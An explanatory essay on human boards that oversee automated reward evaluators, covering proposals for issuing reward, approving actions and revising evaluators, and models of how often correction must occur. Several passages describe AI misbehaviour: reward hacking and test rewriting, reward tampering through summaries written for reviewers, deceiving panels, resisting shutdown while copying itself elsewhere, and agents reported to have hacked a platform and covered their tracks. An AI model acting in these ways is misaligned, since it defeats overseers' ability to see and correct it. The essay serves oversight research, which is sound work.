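# Human boards over automated reward evaluators: how they would work and where they fail

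## Reward evaluators, runaway optimisation and the idea of human control

Many AI systems learn by trial and error to increase a number, the reward, that scores their behaviour. People cannot grade millions of actions by hand, so developers leave the grading to an automated component, and much then depends on how well that component measures what people want. One proposed safeguard for cases where it measures badly is a human board, a group of people with formal power to give or withhold the reward, block the system's actions, or change the scoring.

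### Reward, agent and reward evaluator

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. The AI system is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or the contents of a web page, then chooses an action and gets a reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its reward over time. Some rewards are easy to write down. In backgammon, an example the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, every move earns zero until the game ends, and the final position earns between −192 and +192 points, depending on how the game ended and on the stakes. Judging a position halfway through the game is much harder, because its value depends on every future roll of the dice.

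Most tasks outside games have no built-in score, so somebody has to build a component that computes one, called the reward evaluator. In an invented example, a video service with 40 million viewing sessions a day uses an agent to pick each viewer's next video. Its evaluator gives the agent one point for every cent of advertising revenue and every minute watched, so a viewer who watches a ten-minute cooking video and brings in three cents earns the agent 13 points. This is a proxy reward, which captures only part of what people want. The formula doesn't include whether viewers are glad they watched or come to no harm, which the owners presumably also care about.

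*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the three groups of evaluators that developers now use on large AI models.

- **Coded tests** check a result by program. They run a piece of software against its unit tests, or compare a mathematical answer with the right one. The video service's formula is a close relative.
- **Preference models** learn from people, who look at two outputs and choose the better one. In the usual version, if the model scores the two outputs *a* and *b*, it predicts that people will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The video service could train such a model by asking viewers which of two evenings of videos they would rather have had.
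- **AI graders** put another AI model in the place of the human judges. A language model could read a record of each session and mark it against written criteria.

Each kind of evaluator has its own blind spots. According to Wang and colleagues, preference models tend to reward an authoritative tone or neat formatting because the people who supplied the comparisons favoured them. An AI grader passes on the biases of its underlying model. Coded tests often check only the final answer, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning can score as well as a sound derivation.

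Some of these evaluators already learn from human feedback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described a design in which a user's feedback trains a reward model at the same time as the reward model trains the agent. They saw it as an advantage that the user doesn't have to comment on everything the agent does, since agents can need weeks of play to learn a single video game. But this means the reward model scores most of the agent's behaviour without any person having looked at it.

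### The boat-racing agent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

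The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

This is over-optimisation, which means pursuing a proxy reward past the point where doing so still helps the people who set it. A player who is trying to finish the race tends to hit targets by racing well, but a search that looks for points anywhere can find ways to score without racing well. Researchers have since described this relation mathematically. Later examples include coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

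Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing. It was harmless because the boat could affect nothing outside the game, anyone watching could see the result, and the researchers could change the score and start again. Most failures of this type share at least some of those features. Leike and colleagues list several factors that affect how dangerous a failure is. An agent with a web browser and the whole internet can do more than one with a single robot arm. The task matters too, since cleaning a room leaves more room for damage than choosing music. A more capable agent finds more surprising strategies, but it is also better at avoiding unsafe situations.

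Here, a catastrophic failure is harm from over-optimisation that is too large or too lasting for anyone to correct afterwards. Suppose the video service's agent fills a week with dull clickbait. The owners lose some goodwill, adjust the formula and carry on. Now suppose that during an epidemic the same agent shows tens of millions of people false claims about a vaccine because those claims hold their attention. The same change to the formula would fix the flaw in the score, but it would not cure people who had already fallen ill. Wang and colleagues argue that such growth in harm is to be expected, because a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure once a more capable model handles complex work at scale.

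### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that people could lose control of the machines they build is much older than automated reward evaluators. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article by Norbert Wiener that grew out of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, is an early statement of it. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He argued against the comfortable belief that people must always be able to interfere with a machine they have made.

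He granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but objected that they may do so too late. A driver who sees a wall may still hit it because the car covers the distance before the driver can react. Criticism of a fast machine may likewise come long after it is relevant.

Human control can fail even when people are fast enough to intervene, because it works by feedback and so needs information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the situation with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a computer's standards,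 and the owner could have shut it down at any time but did not know that it needed to stop.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A proxy reward is such an imitation. Russell recalls a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing put more trust in the off switch, imagining that people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Wiener warned that people may not recognise such moments until they have passed.

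Part of Wiener's evidence came from a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM. Samuel had reported that the program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener thought such machines were no longer completely under their maker's control. Samuel disagreed in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

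The boat in the lagoon fits both accounts fairly well. Samuel could say that the boat circles for targets because of the score, which people chose, while Wiener could say that those people did not foresee the circling. Samuel's argument is about where a machine's purposes come from. The argument about time does not depend on that, because a factory with no will of its own can still fill a warehouse with bottles.

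Neither man changed his position much. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to do better by some "criterion of merit", which is close to what a reward evaluator now supplies. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's later writing showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that those who followed him were blaming the computer for human failings.

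### In the loop and on the loop

People can intervene in two different ways, and the standard terms for these owe much to the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it. The US Defense Department calls the second arrangement "human-supervised" in its directive on the subject (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

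In AI systems generally, a person is in the loop when nothing proceeds until that person approves it, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The two arrangements differ in their default, meaning what the system does or receives when people have not answered. For example, the video service could hold back every new type of recommendation until someone approved it, or release them all while staff watched the figures.

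The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not establish how much control a person has. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence has an operator in the loop, since it recommends a response and waits for the command to fire, but the operator must decide almost instantly for the interception to work. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. More recent definitions set requirements for the human's role. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), requires at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential in real time, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

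### One pass through the loop

Suppose the video service sets up a board of seven people that meets every Thursday. The board is on the loop, meaning that recommendations go out without waiting for it. The review interval, which is the time between the board's opportunities to change or stop the system, is one week.

On a Monday, the agent hits on a new pattern in which it follows one alarming health video with another, and some viewers stay up for three hours. Such a session brings in 180 minutes and 40 cents, and the evaluator scores it at 220 points, against 13 for the cooking video. The evaluator has applied its formula correctly, and training now pushes the agent towards more sessions of this kind.

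The board has time to review 50 sessions a week out of 280 million, so it needs a rule for choosing them. The rule could be to draw at random, follow up complaints, or take the sessions with the highest rewards. If one session in 10,000 shows the new pattern, a weekly random draw of 50 will include an example about once in 200 weeks, whereas a list of the sessions with the highest rewards might contain one straight away.

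Suppose an example does arrive on Thursday. The members see which videos the viewer watched and for how long, and perhaps the session's score of 220 points. The score is informative, but seeing it also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook contrary evidence. Each member then decides whether the session was acceptable.

Five members find it unacceptable and two do not. The board condemns the session if it votes by simple majority, but if its rule requires unanimity, it takes no action and the 220 points stand.

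Suppose the majority rules and the verdict binds the company. Taking away the reward for one session out of so many would hardly affect the agent, so engineers have to turn the verdict into something the evaluator can apply to every session. They might write a rule that deducts 300 points from any session with more than an hour of health videos. Or they might train a stand-in reviewer, a model that predicts the board's verdicts and acts in its place. They choose the rule, and it goes live on Friday. The response delay is the time from the start of a failure that the board could see to the moment its intervention takes effect. Here it is four days, and in that time the agent has served about 160 million sessions. If too few members had turned up to vote, the default would have applied, and the old formula would have stayed in force.

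The three-hour session now earns −80 points, less than the cooking video, so further training steers the agent away from it and towards whatever else scores well. The agent may settle on cooking or move on to alarming videos about money. It may also stop at 59 minutes of health videos, which stays within the new rule and still earns about 72 points. If the agent also writes the summaries that board members read, training could favour wording that wins their approval regardless of how the session went. That would be reward tampering, which means obtaining reward by influencing the evaluator, its inputs or the people behind it instead of doing the task. In each case, the evaluator scores the new behaviour as it scored the old, and the board gets its next 50 sessions the following Thursday.

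## Where the board sits: three kinds of proposal

The video service's board was fairly weak, since engineers had to work out what its verdict meant for every other session. A stronger board could issue the reward itself, approve the agent's actions in advance, or revise the evaluator. People have proposed all three, mostly in short talks and forum posts, and board members would need to know very different things for each.

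### Issuing the reward

*Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?*, a forum post in circulation by May 2023, describes the most literal version, in which a panel of people oversees an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's). Every *n* days the AGI receives a punishment of −1, unless the panel votes by a large majority, such as more than 90 per cent, to cancel it and give a reward of +1. The members promise to vote for the reward if and only if the AGI has done nothing horrible.

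When the panel approves, the punishment becomes 0 and the reward becomes +1. When the panel does not vote, perhaps because the AGI has killed its members, the punishment stands and the reward stays at 0, for a total of −1. The punishment and the reward are separate signals so that an AGI that managed to cut off the punishment but could not forge the reward would get 0 indefinitely. Both totals are lower than the +1 it could have earned by behaving. This deters an AGI less if it already expects to lose the vote, since cutting off the punishment then improves its score from −1 to 0.

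At the video service, the old formula stayed in force if too few members turned up, whereas in this proposal the lack of a board decision counts against the agent. That makes sense if the main fear is that an agent will silence the board, but a deadlock would also punish an agent that had done nothing wrong. With seven members and a 90 per cent rule, a single dissenter is enough to deadlock the board.

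The signals also need the right weight. The proposer wants them to outweigh everything else the AGI might care about, but not so heavily that they cause "paralysis or fanaticism". The video service shows how hard that is. At 13 points a session, the agent earns about 3.6 billion points in an ordinary week, so a verdict worth one point either way would make no difference. If the owners multiply the verdict by 4 billion, losing a vote leaves the agent 8 billion points worse off than winning it. But if the agent could draw every viewer into the 220-point pattern of alarming health videos, it would earn about 62 billion points in a week and come out far ahead even after losing the vote.

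In general, if misbehaving gains the agent *G* points and the board notices with probability *p*, a weight of *w* deters it only when 2*pw* is greater than *G*. Here *G* is about 58 billion. If the board has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, *w* has to exceed 290 billion. At that weight, trying a harmless new type of video with a one-in-10,000 chance of upsetting the board reduces the agent's expected score by 58 million points, as much as it earns from 4.5 million ordinary sessions. An agent that maximised its score would therefore try almost nothing new. The owners also have to estimate *G* in advance, which means guessing how well a strategy they have not thought of would score.

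The proposer suggests protecting the signal with digital signatures that the AGI would have to check, and with a running count of uses, so that nobody could replay an old approval. Developers might also keep the AGI from reading its own code by running parts of it in encrypted form. The proposer admits that people won't do this if it is too slow, and that it doesn't seem very robust.

A commenter objected that a capable AGI might deceive the panel, change itself so that the signals no longer affect it, or wait out a period of punishment and then pursue its aims. To prevent the last of these, the proposer considered a rule that later rewards can never make up for an earlier failure. The proposer noted that this might make the AGI useless, in which case nobody would adopt the design. The rule would also leave an agent that had failed once with very little to lose.

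Since the arrangement has no end date, the panel's members will need successors. The proposer wants a method that keeps the AGI from joining the panel or placing a representative on it, and suggests that the members might choose their own replacements. That would make it harder for an outsider to get in, but a group that gained control of the panel could keep it permanently.

The members don't need to know much, because they only have to decide every *n* days whether the AGI has done something horrible since the last vote. In principle this could deter a takeover or a massacre, because either would be obvious and would end the rewards. It would do little about harm that builds up slowly or that nobody traces to the agent. The agent also can't learn much from the votes. A weekly vote produces 52 numbers a year, and a −1 doesn't show which of the week's 280 million choices was the problem.

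The proposer's answer is that the AGI should not need to learn from the votes. Developers would tell it how the signals work and make maximising them its primary goal, so that it avoids horrible acts because it foresees the verdict. It is doubtful that anyone can give an agent such a goal. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, explains why. An agent of this type compares plans using a learned estimate of how good each would be, because the reward arrives only afterwards. That estimate can differ from the reward in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned values count against it, even though the drug would be highly rewarding to the brain. After years of panel votes, an AGI could likewise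 end up aiming at something other than the panel's approval.

### Approving actions

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested placing people earlier, before the agent acts. In a short talk in December 2023, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he described this idea and called it "deeply flawed in its own ways".

He saw a problem even if developers managed to make their most powerful systems do basically what people intend. AI would come to outperform people at practically every job, and companies run by AI would make decisions faster and be easier to manage than those run by people. Owners would then have a strong incentive to hand AI more and more decisions, and the same could happen in armies and governments.

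Under Schulman's remedy, which he called a leash, an AI must ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person has to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them on it. Somebody has to define which actions are consequential. Schulman's examples were a transaction above a certain value and a decision that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. He thought developers could start at once, because the rule would already improve security. An assistant that asks before it spends its owner's money or gives a password to another website is a harder target for phishing.

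Under the leash, the default is inaction, so the agent waits if the board is slow. The number of consequential actions determines how often the board has to act. Members need to know a lot because they must judge each proposal on its merits, whatever its field. But they can stop an irreversible act before it happens, which a board that votes on past behaviour cannot do.

Suppose an AI-run company faces 300 consequential decisions a day, and that explaining each one to a board member and testing whether they understood it takes 20 minutes. Even if only one member handles each decision, each member of a seven-person board would need to work more than 14 hours a day. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to get rid of a rule that slows things down.

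He thought involving regulators was an even more serious flaw, because they would be pressured to stop AI from doing things it should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, where he said trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI. Companies gain from a higher threshold for what counts as a consequential action and threatened occupations gain from a lower one, so both would push to change the definition for reasons that have little to do with where harm is likely.

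Even a well-chosen threshold can miss harm that builds up from small acts. No sensible definition of a consequential action would include recommending one alarming video to one viewer, so the video service's agent could make many such recommendations without ever having to ask the board. To catch the pattern, the definition would also have to cover changes in the agent's general behaviour, such as any new type of recommendation that will reach more than 100,000 people.

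The model itself would enforce the rule, which is why Schulman admitted that "leash" was a slight misnomer. That fits his assumption that the AI does what its developers intend. If it doesn't, the same AI still decides whether to ask for approval, and then explains the action to the person who must judge it. Owners could enforce part of the rule from outside. For example, a bank could hold every payment above $10,000 until two people sign, however unimportant the AI thinks the payment is. But an outside check covers only the actions that somebody thought to list.

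### Revising the evaluator

A board that controls the evaluator decides what counts as good behaviour, and the evaluator applies that decision to millions of cases, so the board doesn't need to judge every action.

One well-known design seems to rule this out. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched a brain-inspired agent. Its world model predicts what will happen. Its "intrinsic cost" module turns the present or predicted state of the world into a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. The module is therefore a reward evaluator with the sign reversed. LeCun suggested that the cost could rise with damage, extreme heat or a low battery, and fall when the agent meets something new, is praised or sees that people nearby are happy.

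LeCun wanted neither learning nor outside modification to alter the module, because the agent's behaviour might otherwise collapse or drift in a bad direction. An immutable module prevents the agent from rewriting its own purposes, but it also prevents people from correcting a mistake in them.

Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that mistakes are likely, because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent either controllable or kind. Some of LeCun's suggested drives work against control. If a low battery raises the cost, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Curiosity gives it a reason to get away from people who offer it nothing interesting to do. Byrnes thought removing these drives would not be enough,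 because an agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also does better with more resources and less interference.

LeCun used only a few phrases to describe the drives that would make the agent kind, so Byrnes worked out what they might mean in practice. People watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The developers combine the ratings, counting pain as negative, then train a model to predict the combined score and freeze that model inside the cost module.

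If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on morphine and heroin drips, and in their delirium they thanked it for carrying on, the scene could earn full marks on the four good questions and the lowest mark for pain, which is the best possible score. Byrnes thought some failure of this kind was pretty likely, though he did not predict this exact outcome. A wide search for high scores would find such errors, much as the boat found its lagoon.

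A commenter pointed out that LeCun's module probably takes the world model's internal variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes had suspected this too, but he didn't see how the design could work, because the world model keeps learning and its variables may change in meaning while the module stays frozen. If he is right, even a module that was correct at first could need revision later.

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes's post that mutable and immutable differ only in degree. A fixed module can be seen as one that learns extremely slowly, updating each time engineers build a new version of the AI. Developers would then settle the intrinsic cost "very slowly, with governance and caution". Leventov also wanted the upper levels of the world model to change slowly, so that safety modules and people's understanding of the AI could keep up. He thought six months, a typical gap between releases,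 might be much too short. He suggested that perhaps little should change within any five years, because that seemed to him the minimum realistic time for people in general to adjust to an alien kind of mind.

A board on that schedule would have years to study each revision. But a mistake could also last for years, so the schedule suits an evaluator whose mistakes do tolerable damage in the meantime. It would not have suited the video service, whose faulty formula needed correcting much sooner.

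Leventov's longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after LeCun's architecture, proposed an automatic check for trouble between revisions. A module called the Altruism Controller would record how much each plan depended on drives that favour people and how much on drives for things like power and resources. Saving energy would normally dominate when the robot planned a small movement, but the happiness of the people around it should count for more when it planned a whole day. If the plan for a day depended unusually heavily on gaining resources, the controller would make the robot plan again. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it. He compared the robot's weak points with people's susceptibility to social media and cults, which he thought society had to address through governance and better incentives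 because individuals could not easily fix it themselves.

Leventov also wanted components that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning, and he noted that people disagree about these. A commenter replied that settling the disagreement would not help, because even if only one person's opinion mattered, the commenter would still have no idea what code to write.

This is a serious difficulty for a board. A voting rule can turn seven opinions into one decision, but somebody then has to turn that decision into a formula, as the video service's engineers did with their one-hour limit. To revise an evaluator well, the members or their engineers must predict how the agent will respond to the new version, which is much harder than recognising a bad session. If they succeed, they can prevent a whole class of repeated failures, including ones too small for anybody to review individually.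 They still wouldn't prevent a single irreversible act, because they revise the evaluator only after seeing what it rewards.

### Rewards that users adjust

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed far more frequent revision in their 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Byrnes quotes at length. They expected future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards drawn from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would select and combine these quantities to suit the user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", it might compute the reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. As in the design by Leike and colleagues, the user's feedback would keep adjusting the reward. Silver and Sutton hoped that a little feedback could guide a lot of learning.

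Developers have already used a simpler form of user guidance. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat system whose users could mark a reply with a "love" reaction. The researchers used data on which replies had received one to train a model that estimates the probability of a love reaction to any new reply. They used this estimate to judge planned changes to the chat system, and also as a reward in training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The users resemble a very large board whose members never meet, though whoever sets the balance between the three rewards has more influence than any single user.

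A user in either arrangement only needs to know whether they are satisfied, and can give feedback every day. That should catch failures the user can feel. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discussed a standard example of AI risk, an AI that makes paperclips until they cover the world. He suggested that a system that responded to people's distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He added that the approach needs an enormous amount of research.

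However, people may not feel the harm in time, or at all. A viewer who stays up for three hours watching alarming health videos might well click the heart button on them. Some of the harm may fall on people who give no feedback, and a board could help by speaking for them.

Byrnes raised a more basic objection. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts the user's satisfaction, the agent can score well by pressuring the user. He pictured the plan as a formula with 100 measurements, each with a coefficient that feedback can raise or lower, and called the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting rewards something dangerous, choosing between them does not help.

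The weakest step in the argument is the claim that every setting would be dangerous. Byrnes supports it with examples and challenges readers to write down a reward he cannot find a way to exploit, but he does not prove it. The claim is also about extremely capable agents. A weak agent with a flawed fitness reward might just nag its user to go for walks.

### Keeping the power to correct

Byrnes accepts that revising the reward works today. Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. With the boat-racing agent, they could add rewards for passing points along the course or remove the targets from the lagoon.

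Byrnes expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate what their developers will do. An agent that predicts a shutdown can prepare for it, perhaps by behaving well under observation while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. There might be warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt to hide something. But he fears that developers would treat these like any other fault, adjusting the training until the signs disappeared, and would then believe they had solved the problem.

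His argument concerns future agents that learn mainly from reward. He exempted the language models of 2025, which he thought had learned most of their behaviour from human writing. In July 2026, a group of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Covering tracks differs from resisting shutdown, but this real case of concealment is a problem for any board that depends on seeing what happened.

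Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the episode a warning shot that September, when the company published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Under the draft, the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the models also may not hide their reasoning. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, and Suleyman said it would then use the code to train its models. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document will guide the models' development from 2027.

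These rules would help a board in any of the three positions, since its members need to see what the agent did and be able to stop it. How well the rules work depends partly on how reliably the evaluator detects violations. Suppose Microsoft's evaluator gives one point for a finished task and nothing for a task in which it detects a violation. An agent that finishes 40 per cent of its tasks when it follows the rules, and 90 per cent when it breaks them, scores higher by breaking them unless the evaluator detects more than about 56 per cent of violations.

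The rule on shutdown also has the problem that Byrnes described with the addictive drug. Training can make a model accept shutdown in every test its developers run, but the model may still behave differently in a situation unlike the tests. Cutting the power does not depend on what the model has learned, but somebody has to decide to do it before the model copies itself to another machine.

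## How often the board must correct the reward

Cutting the power or changing the score helps only if somebody does it in time. The video service's board met every Thursday, but nobody had checked whether weekly meetings were frequent enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an agent acting for a person who can describe only part of what they want. It shows what happens if the person never corrects the agent, and when regular corrections are enough.

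### If nobody corrects it

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. The person's overall satisfaction, called utility, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy reward includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase the proxy reward.

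Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents viewers' finite attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

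Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. The agent raises revenue and engagement by 1 an hour, taking the resources equally from the other two.

| Hours | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
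| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 6.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the gains outweigh the losses. In the first hour, the two proxy attributes together gain 2 points and the other two lose 0.4. In the sixth hour, the proxy attributes gain another 2 points, but the other two lose 5.5. The last four minutes alone reduce utility by 1.9.

A board that wants the best result has to stop the agent after four hours. To avoid ending up worse off than at the start, it has to stop the agent within six hours, including the wait for the next review and the time needed to carry out the decision. A board that meets weekly would find utility at 14.1. A board that meets every five hours would find utility at 19.5 at its first meeting, well above the starting level, so the members might reasonably let the agent continue, but the whole gain would be gone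 an hour later. The proxy reward rises the whole time, so the board couldn't use it to detect the decline.

The final loss is small here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds without such a floor. Its condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will end up below it, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every optimisation method. They also proved that if the condition fails, an agent could pursue some incomplete proxy forever while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

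A smaller invented example shows how a loss can grow without limit. It has only two attributes, revenue *r* and well-being *w*, with the resource limit 2^*r* + 2^*w* ≤ 16 and a proxy that counts only revenue. Both start at 3, so utility, their sum, is 6. When revenue reaches 3.9, well-being falls to 0.1 and utility to 4. At a revenue of 3.99, utility is 0.8, and at 3.999 it is −2.5. Revenue can never reach 4, but the agent keeps raising it, and each time it closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap, well-being falls by another 3.3 points.

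The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that every attribute competes for the same resources and that the agent never stops optimising. In practice, some attributes may rise together, as when viewers who are glad they watched come back and bring in more revenue. But competition between attributes is common enough that a board should expect some.

### When regular correction works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then added a person who looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Their first result is that if the person wants a guarantee against the worst possible agent, the best plan is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

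An agent may do enormous damage for a tiny gain. For example, it could raise revenue by 0.01 an hour while reducing well-being by 100 an hour. After one minute, well-being would be down by 1.7 points and revenue would have hardly changed. Even a board that met every second wouldn't solve this, because for any interval, however short, some agent is wasteful enough to do net harm within it.

To get a more useful answer, they assumed that the agent is efficient, meaning it damages the missing attributes only as much as its gains require. More exactly, no other possible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient recommender may still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

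If the agent is efficient, the board can choose a proxy that is safe for a while. To do this, it needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility the attribute adds per unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so moving a small amount of resources from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, an efficient agent that increases the proxy also increases utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state.

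The review interval must be short enough that the world stays within the region where the guarantee holds. Between reviews, the world can move no farther than the agent's speed multiplied by the interval. At each review, the board recalculates the sensitivities and changes the proxy if necessary. The recommender that raises its two attributes by 1 an hour starts to do net harm after six hours. If it worked ten times faster, the board would have only 36 minutes. An interval that suits today's agent may therefore be too long for the next version, even if the reward and the board stay the same.

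The board also has to know which attributes matter most at the moment, including those that nobody measures. Ranking attributes is easier than knowing the board's complete utility, which could all be put into the reward, leaving the board little to do. But after four hours, the recommender's board would have to notice that well-being had become as urgent as revenue, and well-being is the attribute designers find hardest to measure. The guarantee also requires that the agent not interfere with the board's changes.

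The model also leaves out irreversible harm. Suppose the board arrives after six hours, when utility has fallen back to 16, and replaces the proxy with one that counts diversity and well-being. The agent would then return utility to its peak of 20. In reality, viewers who have left may not return, and some harm is permanent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule can therefore help a board avoid a gradual, reversible decline, but it does not guarantee that the board will avoid catastrophic failure.

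They also considered an agent that leaves every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged. At each review, the board would put the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy. In the recommender example, the board could start with revenue and diversity. The agent would move these from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, then stop because no better trade between them exists. A second proxy with engagement and well-being would bring utility to 20. The board could wait as long as it liked between the two proxies, since the agent never overshoots. However, nobody knows how to make an agent hold constant the many things its designers have not written down. Such an agent might also prevent well-being from improving on its own.

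### How much a board can convey

So far we have assumed that the board can hand over a whole new proxy at every review, but a real board may convey much less information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so a yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, and usually less. If a board approves the agent's behaviour 99 times out of 100, its verdicts carry about 0.08 bits each on average.

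Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how many bits a reward needs to be safe without later correction. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the highest-reward outcome it can bring about.

One definition of catastrophe compares a robot's performance with two baselines. A robot with random, untrained behaviour would probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximised a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two baselines. In this account, danger comes from competence, because an incompetent agent can't do much damage even with a bad reward.

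The theorem says that a safe reward must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold *v* and *q*, which is roughly what a capable agent would achieve with an unrelated reward:

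*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))

If *v* is 0.5 and *q* is one in a million, *D* is about 9 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, the reward needs at least 9 million bits.

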